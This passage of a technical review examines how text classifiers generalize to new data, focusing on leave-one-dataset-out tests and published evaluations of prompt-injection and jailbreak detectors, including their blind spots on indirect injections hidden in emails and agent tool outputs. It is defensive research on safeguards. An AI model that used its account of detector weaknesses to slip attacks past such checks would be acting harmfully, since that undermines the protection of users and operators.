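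Edman and colleagues conclude that this kind of generalization is "quite impossible" for specialist classifiers built on BERT, but they did not test this. All the encoder results they cite come from models trained on the same dataset they were tested on, and they did not run any encoder through the leave-one-out experiment. The claim is true for some of the 17 tasks, because a BERT with a fixed set of classes can't answer a question about new categories. They could still have trained a BERT on the yes-or-no labels of 35 datasets and tested it on the remaining one.

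HIPPO's results on model size are also limited. With all datasets included in training, the version with 32 billion parameters averaged 71.7, only 1.4 points more than the version with 4 billion. The version with 0.6 billion averaged 29.4, largely because it often failed to answer "yes" or "no". A classification head would have prevented that, so the score is weak evidence of how well small models handle context.

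Edman and colleagues also prompted GPT5-mini, a small commercial model from 2025. It averaged 55.3 on all 17 tasks and 74.6 on the five yes-or-no tasks, close to HIPPO with the tested dataset left out. The prompts contained no definitions or annotation rules, so some of its errors may be reasonable disagreements with the annotators.

None of these scores shows whether a prompted model relies on cues. It could have learned to do so in pretraining, and Cheremetiev and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models gave too much weight to the names of sensitive groups and flagged harmless texts. HIPPO did almost perfectly on the harmless sentences of the multilingual version of HateCheck, but it did poorly on slurs in other languages. A model that doesn't recognize a slur won't flag a sentence that quotes it, so the high score on harmless sentences is weak evidence that HIPPO recognized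 the quotations as quotations.

### Misspelled and misheard words

Typing errors and faulty speech recognition change the words but leave the meaning mostly intact, so they should hurt a classifier that depends on exact words. Sijan, Rifat and colleagues tested this in Bangla in *Beyond Clean Text* (2026). They trained models on clean news text to find the word in a sentence that names an event, such as an attack or an election, and to identify the type of event. The models labelled words rather than whole texts, so the results are only indirect evidence about text classifiers. The table gives macro F1 on clean text, automatic transcripts of news broadcasts, and text with simulated typing errors.

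| Model | Clean text (%) | Transcripts (%) | Typing errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BanglaBERT-large (encoder) | 68.9 | 58.3 | 50.3 |
| XLM-R-large (encoder) | 70.6 | 56.9 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (decoder) | 54.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B (decoder) | 60.6 | 59.5 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (decoder) | 57.6 | 55.2 | 54.6 |

Sijan and colleagues conclude that the decoders are more robust, and the decoders' scores did fall less. Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of 2.7 points under the two kinds of noise, while XLM-R-large lost 11.4. But XLM-R started so much higher that it still had the best average on noisy text, 59.2 against 56.6 for Gemma. It stayed ahead when the researchers added transcripts to the training data. For an operator who expects noisy text, the score on that text matters more than the size of the drop. The scoring may also understate the decoders' performance, because it counts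 an answer as wrong if the model includes one extra word ending.

To find out what caused the encoders' losses, the researchers looked at sentences in which 40% of the words had typing errors. When the errors affected the event word, the larger decoders did significantly better than the encoders. When they affected only the surrounding words, most of the differences disappeared, and XLM-R often beat the smaller decoders. The encoders therefore depended more on the spelling of the event word. The decoders may have inferred the damaged word from its context or seen more misspelled Bangla in pretraining.

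In a similar English test, Bhargava and colleagues inserted random characters into 30% of the content words of MNLI pairs that were difficult for their encoders. BERT's accuracy fell by 29 points on contradictions and rose by 18 on entailments, while RoBERTa's fell by 8 and rose by 12. With less evidence, both encoders answered "entailment" more often, which is also the answer that the overlap cue suggests.

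### Generative classifiers

All the fine-tuned models above are discriminative classifiers, which means that they learn the probability of the label given the text, $p(y \mid x)$. A generative classifier learns how likely each text is given a label and then applies Bayes' rule:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \; p(y)\,p(x \mid y), \qquad \log p(x \mid y) = \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, y)$$

In practice, a developer puts the label in front of each training text and trains a decoder to predict the text token by token. To classify a new email, the decoder computes the probability of the whole email once after "phishing" and once after "harmless". It then picks the label that gave the higher probability. This takes one pass through the model per class, so it is slow when there are many classes.

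*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) argues that having to model the entire text makes a classifier less likely to rely on a single cue. Once a discriminative phishing filter can predict most labels from "verify", it has little left to learn. In a generative filter, "verify" is only one token out of perhaps 200, and the other 199 still contribute to the loss. The paper reports that generative classifiers, using decoders for text and diffusion models for images, outperform discriminative ones under realistic distribution shifts. The method also doesn't require a list of cues to avoid.

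A generative classifier can avoid a shortcut that training happened to favor, but not one that really is the best way to predict labels in the training data. By Bayes' rule, a perfect generative model and a perfect discriminative model of the same emails would assign the same probabilities to the labels. If "verify" is 19 times as common in phishing as in harmless mail, both would give it that much weight as evidence, and both would give wrong probabilities when the ratio changed.

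Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, cite the finding about shortcuts without disputing it, but their experiments show that the choice also depends on model size and the amount of training data. They trained several kinds of generative classifier and an ordinary encoder from scratch, in three sizes, on nine datasets. With one layer, only the encoder kept improving as the training data grew, and it finished ahead of the others. With twelve layers and few training examples, two of the generative designs did better than the encoder. The researchers tested robustness by deleting or replacing random tokens, which doesn't reveal whether a classifier depends on a particular cue. Because they used no pretrained weights, the results may not carry over to fine-tuned models.

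A model that can generate text is not necessarily a generative classifier. Girón and colleagues gave their decoders a classification head, and Edman and colleagues computed HIPPO's loss only on the answers, so neither trained a model to predict the texts given their labels. Their decoders' gains on unfamiliar datasets therefore didn't come from being trained as generative classifiers.

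## Testing on datasets left out of training

Developers often pool several labelled datasets to give a classifier more varied training data. If they split the pool at random, every dataset ends up in both halves, so the test score estimates accuracy only on new texts from the same sources. A leave-one-dataset-out test estimates accuracy on a source the classifier has never seen. With $K$ datasets, the developer trains $K$ classifiers, each on all the datasets but one, and tests each classifier on the dataset missing from its training:

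$$\mathrm{LODO}_i = \mathrm{Metric}\left(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\, D_i\right)$$

Here $f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i}$ is the classifier trained without dataset $D_i$, and the metric can be accuracy, AUC or any other score. The deployed classifier is normally trained separately on all $K$ datasets, so the test evaluates the training method rather than that classifier.

The method comes from research on domain generalization, the attempt to build models that work on kinds of data missing from their training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a testbed for such models and argued that a training method is incomplete without a rule for choosing among versions of the model. If a developer keeps whichever version scores best on the left-out dataset, that score is no longer a fair estimate of performance on a new source, because the dataset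 influenced the choice.

### Malicious prompts from 18 datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied the test to classifiers that flag malicious prompts to language models. Fomin, who works at the AI security company Zenity, pooled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include requests for dangerous information, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password. The harmless ones include office emails and everyday questions. Fomin merged two datasets that share a setup, then left each of the resulting 17 out of training in turn.

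Fomin used linear probing rather than fine-tuning an encoder. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 stays frozen, and a linear classifier sorts the prompts using the 4,096 numbers (activations) that Llama's last layer produces at the end of the user's message. The results are therefore indirect evidence about fine-tuned encoders, which can change their internal features to suit the training datasets.

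In five-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the pool at random into five parts and tests a classifier on each part after training it on the other four. Fomin's classifiers had an AUC of 0.996 in this test and 0.912 on datasets left out of training. The share of pairs in which they ranked a harmless prompt above a malicious one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Six of the datasets also have official test sets, so accuracy can be compared for each dataset separately.

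| Dataset | Contents | Test set from a familiar source (%) | Dataset left out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, hijacked instructions, harmless prompts | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks, role-play, harmless prompts | 95.8 | 77.8 |
| Enron | Harmless office emails | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| SafeGuard | Manipulated context, harmless prompts | 97.9 | 96.7 |
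| Deepset | Overridden instructions, harmless prompts | 80.2 | 77.7 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, which could explain a difference as small as SafeGuard's, but the 25-point drop on Jayavibhav is far too large to be explained that way. The familiar-source scores also don't predict which datasets will lose the most accuracy when left out of training. Mosscap had the highest familiar-source score of the six and lost 20 points, while Deepset had by far the lowest and lost 2.5.

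Results varied just as much within one type of attack. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but accuracy was 91% on AdvBench and 43% on HarmBench when each was left out of training. Results also depended on the underlying language model. On InjecAgent, where the attacks arrive in the output of a software tool, the classifier built on Llama detected 98.9% of attacks and one built on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 detected none. The Qwen classifier's AUC was 0.998 in cross-validation, slightly above Llama's, but 0.829 with datasets left out. For models other than Llama, Fomin used the layer that did best on the left-out datasets, a practice Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn against, so those models' scores may be somewhat too high.

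The 95% confidence interval for Llama's left-out AUC, 0.911 to 0.915, overstates the test's precision. It is calculated with the 105,000 prompts as the sample, but for predicting accuracy on a new source, the sample is the 17 datasets. Accuracy averaged 80.6% across the datasets and ranged from 43% to 99.6%. If they were a random sample of sources, the 95% confidence interval for the average would be about 72% to 89%. Accuracy on any one new source could be well outside that range.

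The 0.912 is also hard to interpret because it pools the predictions of 17 different classifiers into one ranking. In many of the pairs used to calculate it, one classifier scored the malicious prompt and another scored the harmless one. If the second classifier tends to give higher scores, the harmless prompt can rank above the malicious one even though both classifiers rank their own datasets well. Fomin also calculated a separate AUC for each of the six datasets that contain both classes, and these ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

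### Recognizing the dataset instead of the attack

Every Mosscap prompt is labeled "malicious" and begins with the same instructions, which tell an assistant to guard the password "LIGHTHOUSE". A classifier trained on some of these prompts can flag the rest just by recognizing the instructions. It might also flag a harmless question to the same assistant, but Mosscap contains none, so its test set could not reveal the mistake.

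Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts, and five contain only harmless ones. In a random split, knowing a prompt's source is therefore nearly enough to label it. Given the sizes of Fomin's datasets, a classifier that could identify only the source, and scored each prompt by the share of malicious prompts in its dataset, would label 90% of the pool correctly and have an AUC of 0.974. That is better than the real classifiers did on left-out datasets, although this one would be useless on a new source.

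The source dataset is easy to identify. A linear classifier that Fomin trained on the same activations identified the right dataset 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. This shows that the information is available to an attack classifier, but not how much the classifier uses it. Fomin also compared the two classifiers' weights and found a modest overlap. About 9% of the attack classifier's weight lay along the 16 directions that best distinguish the datasets, compared with 0.4% expected by chance.

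The LLMail dataset consists of malicious emails, and the emails in the Enron dataset are all harmless. When the classifier was trained without Enron, it flagged 17% of the Enron emails, the highest false-positive rate on any of the harmless datasets. It may have learned to treat the email format as a sign of an attack, since most of the emails it had seen contained attacks.

Single-class datasets can't explain the whole problem, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain a real mixture of classes (the sixth, BIPIA, is 95% malicious). A classifier can't determine the label just by recognizing one of these datasets, but it can still learn cues that work only within that dataset, such as the typical phrasing of its harmless prompts.

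### What happened when Fomin deleted the shortcuts

To look for individual shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a model's activations into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Ideally each feature stands for one recognizable concept, such as role-play or emails. Fomin trained a classifier on 131,072 of these features and calculated how much of its weight each feature kept when a dataset was missing:

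$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ with all datasets in training, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight without dataset $i$. A feature with $r_j$ near 1 has about the same weight whichever dataset is left out. Fomin classed 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights as shortcuts because their $r_j$ was below 0.5. This cutoff is arbitrary, and the share of features classed as shortcuts falls from 28% to 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and rises to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

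Deleting these features barely changed the average AUC on the left-out mixed datasets, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap, and suggests that other features make up for the missing ones. More than 100,000 features remained, and many could carry the same information about the source, so the experiment rules out only that the deleted features caused the failures on new datasets by themselves.

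A low $r_j$ is also weak evidence that a feature is a shortcut. Nearly all the attempts to extract a password come from Mosscap, so a feature that detects them would lose weight if Mosscap were left out, even though asking for a secret password is a genuine sign of an attack. Leaving out a dataset can remove the only examples of a kind of attack along with any misleading cues. In a harder test, Fomin left out both datasets of harmful requests at once, and accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%. Evidently, training on each dataset had helped the classifier with the other. Operators also care about failures on new kinds of attack, but fixing those failures requires more varied training data. None of the seven standard fixes for dataset-specific learning that Fomin tried closed the gap.

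### Fine-tuned encoders on outside datasets

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) fine-tuned two small encoders, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on prompts from three datasets. They compared them with a linear classifier that uses only word and word-pair counts, weighted so that rarer terms count for more. They used three fixed outside tests instead of leaving out each dataset in turn. The first combines harmful requests from HarmBench with ordinary instructions. The second combines prompt injections with NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks, such as "ignore". The third, Qualifire, already contains both attacks and harmless prompts. The table gives averages over three random splits of the training data.

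| Test prompts | Word counts: macro F1 (%) | RoBERTa: macro F1 (%) | DeBERTa: macro F1 (%) | Word counts: AUC | RoBERTa: AUC | DeBERTa: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held out, same sources | 59.5 | 95.4 | 93.5 | 0.896 | 0.982 | 0.986 |
| HarmBench and instructions | 49.6 | 74.8 | 75.3 | 0.673 | 0.868 | 0.854 |
| Injections and NotInject | 80.8 | 63.6 | 73.1 | 0.923 | 0.834 | 0.878 |
| Qualifire | 67.3 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 0.743 | 0.840 | 0.815 |

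RoBERTa beat the word-count classifier by 36 points of F1 on the held-out test but scored lower on two of the three outside tests. On one of those two, Qualifire, both encoders had a higher AUC than the word-count classifier, which means they ranked the prompts better. Their F1 was lower only because the threshold chosen on familiar prompts worked poorly on the new ones.

Word counts did surprisingly well on NotInject, whose prompts are meant to mislead any classifier that relies on suspicious words. When Akinrele and Gowda added yes-or-no features for typical attack phrases, the F1 fell from 80.8% to 62.1%, so the plain word counts must have been picking up something else. All the injections in this test come from one dataset and all the harmless prompts from another, so any difference in vocabulary between the two could have helped. Single-class datasets can therefore affect the outside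 test as well as the training data.

The study used 694 training prompts, only 190 of them harmless, so it provides little evidence about encoders trained on tens of thousands of examples. DeBERTa's AUC on the NotInject test varied widely across splits, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

Older results cover more models and tasks. In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models on GLUE's standard datasets and tested them on 15 outside datasets. The average score fell by about a fifth. BERT-base fell from 82.1 to 64.1, and ELECTRA-large, the best model, from 89.2 to 74.6. The losses depended heavily on the task. After training on the short film-review phrases of SST-2, BERT-base still averaged 89% on longer reviews of films, businesses and products. It scored 60% on a natural language inference task whose outside data included HANS.

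### Near-copies on both sides of the split

In phishing research, a random split can put versions of the same email in both the training and test sets. DataPhish 2025 contains 3,075 original emails, each in four versions, one written by a person and three rewritten by language models. If 70% of the emails go into training at random, the chance that at least one of a test email's three other versions is among them is $1 - 0.3^3$, or 97.3%. In *CyberCane*, Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) checked a random split from their own earlier work and found that 2,211 of the 2,300 test emails, or 96%, had another version in the training set.

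Their earlier detector compared each email with known examples, so it could benefit directly from these near-copies. It caught 99.7% of the phishing emails that had another version in training and 82.1% of those that did not. Only 89 test emails had no other version in training, so the 82.1% figure has a margin of error of at least 8 points. A fine-tuned encoder doesn't look up its training emails, so near-copies could help it less.

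Leaving out a whole dataset doesn't necessarily solve this, because datasets can share examples. About two-thirds of DataPhish's phishing test emails belonged to families with a near-copy in the training part of Nazario, an older phishing collection. Someone who trained on Nazario and tested on DataPhish would mistake these emails for new ones. Fomin's pool has a milder version of the problem, since its harmless datasets share exact duplicates.

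Before splitting their data, Hakim and colleagues grouped all versions of each email with exact duplicates and emails that had very similar character sequences, which produced 2,699 groups from 12,300 emails. They then assigned each whole group to training, validation or testing. For tests across collections, they also removed any group containing an email that resembled one in the training data. Even after this, ordinary trained classifiers ranked the emails in a new collection well, but their existing thresholds did not work well on it.

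### When the labels change

A classifier can also score badly on a new dataset because its labels follow different rules. Ren, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual version of BERT on OLID, a collection of English social media posts, in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026). The model's macro F1 was 79.5% on OLID's test set and 43.1% on the English part of another collection, MLMA. Ren and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to different standards for what counts as offensive. OLID's labels emphasize direct insults and swearing, while MLMA includes a lot of indirect discrimination. MLMA also uses several labels, such as "hateful", "disrespectful" and "fearful", and the researchers counted a post as offensive unless its only label was "normal".

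The proportion of offensive posts also changed, from about a third in OLID to 88% in MLMA's English posts. On OLID the classifier caught 68% of the offensive posts and, judging from its F1, correctly labeled about 90% of the others as not offensive. If it had kept those rates on MLMA, the new proportions alone would have lowered its macro F1 to about 61%, which is roughly half of the drop.

Few classifiers do well on MLMA by this measure. Labeling every post offensive would give a macro F1 of 47%, which is higher than the transferred classifier's score. When Ren and colleagues added MLMA posts to the training data, the score rose only to between 51% and 54%. Most of the gap from 79.5% therefore remained even for classifiers trained partly on MLMA posts, so a failure to generalize does not explain the whole drop.

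*GLUE-X* includes a rough check on how much of a model's drop in score comes from the outside datasets themselves. Yang and colleagues gave human annotators instructions and a few examples from the original dataset, then had them label texts from the outside datasets. The annotators' average score fell from 87.1 to 80.1, so some of the outside texts must be harder or be labeled by different conventions. But ELECTRA-large lost 14.6 points, about twice as much. The comparison isn't exact, because a model trained on thousands of examples may absorb the original dataset's conventions more thoroughly than a person who has seen a few.

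A developer can separate the causes more directly by having people relabel a few hundred of the new texts under the old rules. If the classifier does well against the new labels but badly against the dataset's own, the two datasets follow different labeling rules. If it does badly against both, it has failed to generalize. Labeling rules can also differ between datasets of prompt attacks. Fomin's "malicious" class includes both plain requests for dangerous information and instructions hidden in an email, but a dataset of prompt injections might count the plain requests as harmless.

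### Accuracy on the line

All these drops could give the impression that held-out scores are worthless for choosing a classifier. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found strong evidence against that. They trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and compared each one's accuracy on held-out images with its accuracy on images from a different source. On many pairs of datasets, the models fell almost exactly on a line:

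$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{new}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{held-out}}) + b$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For one pair of datasets, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models. Changing the architecture, the amount of training data or the length of training moved a model along the line but not off it.

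Accuracy can still drop sharply under this pattern. With $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, for example, a classifier with 95% held-out accuracy would get 74% on the new source, and one with 99% would get 91%. The held-out score would then be a good guide to which classifier to choose, but it would overestimate accuracy on the new source. Yang and colleagues found a similar correlation on most of their text tasks, but when the task was recognizing paraphrases in news, models with higher held-out scores tended to do worse on outside data.

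A trend line across a wide range of scores also helps little when the candidates are nearly tied, like McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT or Fomin's four language models, all four of which had AUCs of 0.996 or more in cross-validation. Miller and colleagues themselves report an exception of this kind for images of breast tissue, where models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

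Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that mislabelled training examples combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make models with higher held-out accuracy do worse on new data, reversing the usual pattern. They argue that shortcuts can contribute by overshadowing the more complex features that define the task. Text classifiers could plausibly have this problem, because labels for toxicity and hate speech contain many mistakes and disagreements, but how often it occurs is not yet known.

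Another possibility is that the usual tests don't involve cues that stop working. On many benchmarks, models that score higher on the held-out test also score higher on outside data, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, question whether such benchmarks are suitable for studying spurious correlations. For example, a set of phishing filters might label some share of emails by whether they contain the word "verify" and guess on the rest. Filters that use the word more often do better on the held-out test, and also on new mail as long as the word indicates the right label more than half the time. The filters would show accuracy on the line even though none of them can recognize phishing. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover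 Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, raise a similar concern about question answering and compare scores on outside datasets with shortcuts already documented in the models.

Averages over a new dataset can hide failures too. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched outside datasets for groups of examples on which models with higher accuracy on the original data did not also have higher accuracy on the new data. According to MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of the patients at another, despite good average results there. Such a search can find some groups by chance, so the most convincing groups are those whose members share a recognizable feature.

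## Released detectors tested on new inputs

In most of the tests so far, researchers trained the classifiers themselves. Developers can also use a finished detector unchanged, such as one of the small encoders that several companies have released to flag prompt injections. Researchers can measure such a detector's error rates on new inputs, but they often can't explain those rates because few companies publish their training data.

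### Harmless prompts with suspicious words

The word "ignore" is typical of prompt injections but also appears in ordinary questions. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, give the example of someone asking whether they can ignore a warning in their code. A popular detector from the company ProtectAI classified the question as an injection. To measure how often detectors make this mistake, Li and Liu built NotInject, the set of 339 harmless prompts that Akinrele and Gowda later used.

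Li and Liu chose the suspicious words in these prompts by ranking all words by frequency, once in a collection of attacks and once in a collection of ordinary prompts, and comparing the ranks:

$$\Delta r(w) = R_b(w) - R_m(w)$$

Here $R_b(w)$ is the rank of word $w$ among ordinary prompts and $R_m(w)$ is its rank among attacks. A word that ranks 50th in attacks and 5,000th in ordinary prompts gets a difference of 4,950. GPT-4o-mini removed words from the top of this list that had no particular connection to attacks, and three people with security expertise rated the rest, which left 113 words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 prompts each with one, two and three of these words, and the researchers checked that all were harmless.

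The table gives the share of NotInject prompts that each detector flagged, along with its results on other harmless prompts and on attacks. The first four detectors are small encoders, as is InjecGuard, which Li and Liu built. Lakera Guard is a commercial service, and the other two are large language models.

| Detector | NotInject flagged (%) | Other harmless prompts flagged (%) | Attacks caught (%) |
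|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 99.1 | 73.2 | 97.1 |
| Deepset | 94.7 | 65.9 | 91.5 |
| Fmops | 94.4 | 65.4 | 93.5 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4 | 13.8 | 48.6 |
| InjecGuard | 12.7 | 14.3 | 77.4 |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4 | 9.1 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4o | 13.3 | 9.2 | 79.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 28.3 |

Li and Liu attribute the false alarms to the suspicious words. That fits ProtectAI v2, which flagged NotInject prompts three times as often as other harmless prompts. The words only partly explain the false alarms from Prompt Guard, Deepset and Fmops, which flagged about two-thirds or more of the other harmless prompts too. A low false-alarm rate on NotInject doesn't show that a detector works well, since Llama Guard 3 had the lowest rate but missed most of the attacks.

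ProtectAI v2 flagged 24% of the prompts with one suspicious word, 52% of those with two and 54% of those with three. The prompts' subjects may account for some of the increase, because 16 of the prompts with one suspicious word are about technical topics such as programming, compared with 41 of those with three. GPT-4o's false alarm rate also rose, from 4% to 21%.

Newer and larger guard models do much better. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), IBM's Granite flagged 1.8% of the one-word prompts and 10.6% of the three-word prompts, while Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged none of the one-word prompts and four (3.5%) of the three-word prompts. NotInject has been available since 2024, so some developers may have trained their models on similar prompts. False alarms can also return when someone adds a new rule. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), adding a component that matches attack phrases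 and their synonyms raised false alarms from 3 to 13. The component flagged requests such as one for instructions for a chemistry demonstration.

Li and Liu warn that NotInject may understate the problem in specialized fields. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) took harmless prompts about security-related topics from public collections and tested detectors on them. One detector they trained had an F1 above 98% on held-out data but flagged about a third of these prompts. None of the three detectors they trained could reach an F1 of at least 95% while flagging 10% or less of these prompts, at any threshold. Shire and Kim selected the prompts to provoke false alarms, so the false-positive rate in ordinary use should be lower.

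### Two detectors with opposite errors

Fomin also tested two released DeBERTa detectors on the prompts from the leave-one-dataset-out test. In the table, indirect injections are those hidden in material such as an email.

| | ProtectAI v2 (%) | Deepset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect injections caught | 8.0 | over 99.9 |
| Jailbreaks caught | 73.6 | 96.6 |
| Password extraction attempts caught | 100.0 | 100.0 |
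| Harmful requests caught | 0.0 | 99.8 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 4.2 | 82.4 |

Deepset's high detection rates overstate its ability to recognize attacks, because a program that flagged 82.4% of prompts at random would also catch 82.4% of attacks. ProtectAI v2 has an acceptable false-positive rate for some uses, but it caught few more indirect injections than random flagging at the same rate would. On an equal mix of indirect injections and harmless prompts, ProtectAI v2 would classify 52% of prompts correctly and Deepset 59%.

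Li and Liu found the same weakness in ProtectAI v2. It detected 89% of the injections in one test set but only 9% of those in BIPIA, a collection of indirect injections. This finding isn't independent of Fomin's, since more than half of Fomin's indirect injections also come from BIPIA. The 0% on harmful requests is a less serious failure, since these aren't prompt injections. Fomin also had to convert whole conversations to plain text with a label for each speaker, a format that may have been new to both detectors.

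Larger guard models can have similar trouble with new attacks. Young's *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on 1,300 prompts from public collections, many of them harmless, and 145 newly written prompts, nearly all of them attacks. The model scored an average of 91.0% on the public prompts but 33.8% on the new ones, for an overall score of 85.3%.

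### Why rare attacks require very few false alarms

As with the phishing filter, precision falls as attacks become rarer. If $\pi$ is the share of prompts that are attacks, $r$ is the detector's recall and $f$ is its false-positive rate, precision is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) argue in *PromptShield* that a usable detector therefore needs an extremely low false-positive rate, and they measure detectors at such rates. They also trained their own detectors, also called PromptShield. The table applies their measured rates to a hypothetical service that receives a million prompts a day, 1,000 of which are attacks.

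| Detector | Recall (%) | False-positive rate (%) | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, default threshold | 22.8 | 2.91 | 228 | 29,071 | 0.8 |
| Prompt Guard, higher threshold | 12.8 | 1.03 | 128 | 10,290 | 1.2 |
| PromptShield, DeBERTa | 31.5 | 0.1 | 315 | 999 | 24 |
| PromptShield, Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3 | 0.1 | 653 | 999 | 40 |

At its default threshold, Prompt Guard would block about 127 harmless prompts for every attack it caught. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about $\pi r$, which is 0.065% for a detector that catches 65% of attacks. Raising the threshold enough to reach that rate also lowers recall. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the Llama version of PromptShield caught 47.5% of attacks, so it would catch 475 attacks a day and raise about 500 false alarms.

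Meta had reported that Prompt Guard caught 71% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, far above the 12.8% that Jacob and colleagues measured. AUC would have been a poor guide to choosing a detector for use at that false-positive rate. Prompt Guard had a higher AUC than InjecGuard (0.874 versus 0.765) but caught fewer attacks (12.8% versus 20.4%).

These results also look very different from Li and Liu's, in which Prompt Guard flagged 73% of ordinary harmless prompts and caught 97% of attacks. The two studies used different prompts, and Jacob and colleagues counted only Prompt Guard's injection label, not its separate jailbreak label. A released detector's error rate therefore means little without the test prompts and the rule for counting alarms.

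PromptShield had some advantages in this comparison. Its training and test attacks came from different datasets, but many followed the same four templates with different wording. Jacob and colleagues also set every detector's threshold using the test data, and acknowledge that they should have used separate validation data. The lowest false-positive rates are imprecise because the test had about 24,000 prompts in total, so a rate of 0.1% corresponds to fewer than 24 false alarms.

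The share of one attack in 1,000 is an assumption, and attacks that would succeed may be rarer. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) analyzes a public contest in which people attacked an email assistant that had several defenses. In the first phase, 0.8% of submissions achieved everything the attacker wanted, and in the second, 0.3% did.

### Detectors inside AI agents

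An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a calendar or a banking service, to carry out tasks. Indirect injections can arrive in any tool's output, so some developers run a detector on every output before the agent reads it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 released detectors in this role.

Liu needed tool outputs that were certain to be harmless. AgentDojo and τ-bench, two sets of test tasks for agents, include the correct tool calls for each task, so Liu ran those calls with no attack present and recorded the outputs. This produced 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks. Liu then planted attacks in the data, ran the calls again, and labelled an output as an attack if it differed from the harmless version.

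The table shows five of the detectors. PIGuard gave the same scores as InjecGuard on every input Liu tried. The false-alarm columns use each detector's default threshold, and the last three columns give recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Detector | Emails, web pages and software documentation flagged (%) | AgentDojo outputs flagged (%) | AgentDojo tasks blocked (%) | AgentDojo attacks caught (%) | τ-bench attacks caught (%) | BIPIA attacks caught (%) |
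|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8 | 30.1 | 69.1 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 |
| PIGuard | 9.4 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Prismor | 57.7 | 6.5 | 17.5 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |

A task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of its outputs. The AgentDojo tasks have 3.5 outputs on average, so flagging 30% of outputs blocked most tasks. The false alarms included routine messages such as "Password updated.", which PIGuard gave the highest possible score, 1.00. Tests on ordinary text gave little indication of these false alarms, as ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2% of business emails.

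Liu compared the detectors' rankings on different tests using Kendall's τ, the share of detector pairs that two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. For recall, it was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, so knowing which of two detectors did better on BIPIA did not help predict which would do better on AgentDojo. Between AgentDojo and τ-bench, it was only 0.28. Rankings by false-positive rate were more consistent across those two tests, with a value of 0.67.

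Liu argues that detectors work on inputs with the same format as their training data. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which would explain its 95.1% score on BIPIA, even though the test used different attack texts. The training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short, standalone prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the tool outputs containing the other nine. Training on an attack's wording evidently didn't help PIGuard detect it inside a tool output, though nine attacks are a small comparison group.

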